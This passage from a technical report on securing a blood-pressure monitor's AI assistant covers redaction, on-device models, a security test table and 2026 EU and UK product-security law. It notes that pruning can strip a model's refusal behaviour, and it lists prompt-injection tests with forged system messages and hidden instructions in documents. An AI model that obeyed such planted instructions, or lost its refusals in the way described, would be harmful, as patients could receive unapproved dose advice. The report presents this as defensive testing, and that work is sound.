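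*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 longer documents, mostly based on real ones. Models gain points for redacting details that must always be removed and lose points for removing text that should stay, and a perfect score is 1. The best small models scored 0.58, while the largest commercial models, equipped with software tools, averaged 0.71. However, using one of those commercial models would mean sending the unredacted text to the cloud, which redaction is meant to prevent.

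People also disagree about what to remove. The 85 participants in the same study matched the researchers' labels for 89 per cent of the details that must always be removed, but for only 48 per cent of those whose removal depends on context. The monitor's app could therefore show users the redacted message and let them change it before sending.

### What redaction does to the answers

Agyemang and colleagues had a small model answer the same prompts with and without redaction. A judging model picked the answer to the original prompt 75 to 80 per cent of the time. Each comparison used only 20 or 50 prompts, and the judging model picked the answer that better addressed the question, without checking whether it was medically correct. Redaction might harm the monitor's answers less, because a doctor's name rarely affects the right advice about a missed tablet.

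Removing the wrong word could do more harm. Yashwant and colleagues' recogniser labelled "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person until they added an exception. If it mistook a drug's brand name for a surname and the name was removed, the model would have to give advice without knowing which tablet the user meant. The developer should give the program a list of drug names to leave alone, and test that every drug name, dose and reading stays in the prompt.

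The access token already identifies the user's account to the backend, so redaction on the phone mainly protects details that the backend doesn't hold, such as a relative's name. The developer could instead redact on the backend to keep the user's own name from the provider, and new redaction patterns would take effect there immediately.

An owner who removes the redaction filter, unlike one who removes a filter against abuse, mostly exposes their own information.

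### A small domain model on the phone

The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is

number of weights × bits per weight / 8

A model with 3 billion weights takes 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Chen and colleagues list several models of about this size made for phones, including versions of Google's Gemini Nano with 1.8 and 3.25 billion weights. They add that many devices still can't sustain long prompts or conversations.

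Shrinking a model to fit on a phone may also weaken its refusals. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning removes weights that seem to matter little. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that pruning can remove weights needed for refusing harmful requests, because those weights contribute little to predicting ordinary text. The model then writes as fluently as before but refuses less often. The developer should therefore run the refusal tests on the compressed model that phones will use.

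The phone's owner can copy the weights, just as they can copy an API key, and then do anything a thief could do with a file stolen from the server. The developer should therefore train a model for phones only on material that doesn't describe real patients.

The app also has to decide which questions the phone can answer. Agyemang and colleagues used a local model with 3 billion weights to sort requests into simple and complex. Of the texts full of personal details, 94 per cent stayed on the device, compared with only 54 per cent of those that identified someone indirectly. When the rest were redacted and rephrased, 0.6 per cent of the personal details in the first group leaked, mainly because only 28 of its 500 texts left the device. The paper's text says sorting took about 0.3 seconds, but its table gives a median of 1.8 seconds for this design.

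The paper did not measure how good the local answers were. "Should I take two tonight?" looks like a simple question, but a wrong answer could hurt someone. *CoSense-LLM* (Akgul, Eplik and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that considers cost and the model's uncertainty before sending a request to the cloud. This can still miss mistakes that the model on the device makes confidently. Sorting questions by subject would be safer for the monitor. The phone could answer questions about fitting the cuff and send anything about changing treatment to the cloud.

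An attacker on hotel wifi could block the connection to the cloud, leaving only the small model available. The app should then show its stored advice instead of letting the small model answer a question that would normally go to the cloud.

The backend design is the best starting point for the monitor. The app can easily remove the user's name and patient number from typed text. It can also answer common questions with text that clinicians have written, which keeps those questions private without putting a model on the phone.

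### One test for each hop

The tests below follow the question from the cuff to the model and back. The developer can automate most of them and run them before every release.

| Hop | Test | Pass condition | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuff to phone | Send a reading from an unpaired device | The app discards it | Specialist |
| Installed app | Search the release for keys and other secrets | The search finds none that works | Automated |
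| Phone to backend | Present an untrusted certificate, then a valid one for another domain | The app sends no prompt and does not retry over HTTP | Automated |
| Encrypted traffic | Train a classifier to recognise ten equally common topics | It does no better than guessing | Specialist |
| Backend login | Replay a request after the token expires | The backend refuses it before calling the model | Automated |
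| Prompt assembly | Send a forged system message and another model's name | Neither reaches the model | Automated |
| Stored conversations | Request one account's conversation from another | The reply is "not found" | Automated |
| Backend to provider | Send 500 requests at once from an account limited to 50 | At most 50 reach the provider | Automated |
| Provider account | Exceed the spending limit on a test key | The provider refuses further calls | Developer, by hand |
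| Shared cache | Send one user's private text from another account | Neither timing nor token counts reveal a match | Specialist |
| Model | Send harmful questions and documents with hidden instructions | No unapproved dose change reaches the phone | Automated for known attacks, specialist for new ones |
| Logs and backups | Send a unique phrase, delete the conversation and search every store after the deletion deadline | The search finds nothing | Automated |
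| Answer to phone | Return an answer containing a link and an image | The app displays plain text and loads neither | Automated |

Some of these tests need a control. Every request fails when the backend is down, so the replay test should first send a valid request and confirm that it succeeds. The developer should also run the certificate test on a copy of the app with its certificate checks turned off, because a test that still passes there is broken.

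The traffic test needs enough recordings to distinguish a small leak from luck. With ten equally common topics, guessing is right 10 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 new recordings, the standard error is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) = 0.95 percentage points

An accuracy above about 12 per cent would therefore suggest that the traffic reveals something about the topic.

A test before release can't catch a setting that changes later, or a login check that fails silently, as METR's did. The monitor's developer should therefore run the login and conversation tests against the live service every day, using accounts that contain no patient data.

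A specialist is worth paying to test for attacks in which a skilled attacker would adapt to the defenses. These include prompt injection, bypassing attestation on a modified phone, and searching the cloud account for a route to the keys. The specialist should repeat these tests after a major change, such as giving the model a new tool.

### What product-security law requires in December 2026

A home blood-pressure monitor is normally a medical device, so most consumer product rules don't apply to it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the main EU regulation on medical devices, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The EU's radio-equipment cybersecurity rules and the UK's product-security regime have similar exemptions. Medical-device law has its own security requirements, and data-protection law covers the patient's information wherever the developer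 stores it.

All three sets of rules could apply if the developer also sells a fitness wristband that measures heart rate, is sold without medical claims and uses the same kind of app and backend.

The UK regime under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has applied since April 29, 2024. It bans default passwords that are shared or easy to guess. The manufacturer must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long the product will get security updates. Those two duties can extend to software supplied for use with the product, such as the phone app. None of the three requirements sets a security standard for the backend, and a wristband could meet them all even if its app accepted any certificate.

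The EU's radio-equipment rules go further. They have applied since August 1, 2025, and also cover products sold in Northern Ireland. According to BSI, a standards and testing organisation, their three aims are to protect networks, protect personal data and prevent fraud. The fraud requirement applies only to equipment that can transfer money. The rules cover the wristband but not the cloud service behind it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026), they end on December 11, 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full.

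Of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties on manufacturers, only the reporting duties apply so far. They began on September 11, 2026, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. Manufacturers must report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), a manufacturer that learns of such a vulnerability has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to follow it with more detail. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the reporting duty also covers older products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports.

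From December 2027, the manufacturer will have to assess the product's security risks and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the Commission's final guidance, adds that manufacturers must test products regularly throughout this period. They must also review whether new threats call for new tests, rather than just repeat the same ones. A small model that the developer put on customers' phones would be part of the product and need the same support.

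The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers more cloud processing than the other two regimes. It applies to remote processing designed by or for the manufacturer if the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions. The regulation's example is a mobile app that needs an interface or database from the manufacturer's own service. The wristband's backend fits this description, so the manufacturer is probably already required to report it if attackers exploit a flaw there.

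The model provider's service is harder to classify. A March 2026 draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* treats a ready-made outside service as a component. The manufacturer must check the supplier's security and reduce the remaining risks in its own product. None of the draft's five worked examples is a hosted language model, but a general model that the developer calls through a provider seems to count as such a component. If the developer instead ran a fine-tuned open model on rented servers, the software the developer wrote to run it would probably count as part of the product, while the rented hardware would not.

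The regulation also lists personal wearable health technology among the products that need a stricter assessment before sale. Manufacturers of these products can avoid an outside assessor by following an approved European standard. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, no such standard had been approved for any product category by July 27, 2026, so the wristband's developer should allow time and money for an outside assessment.
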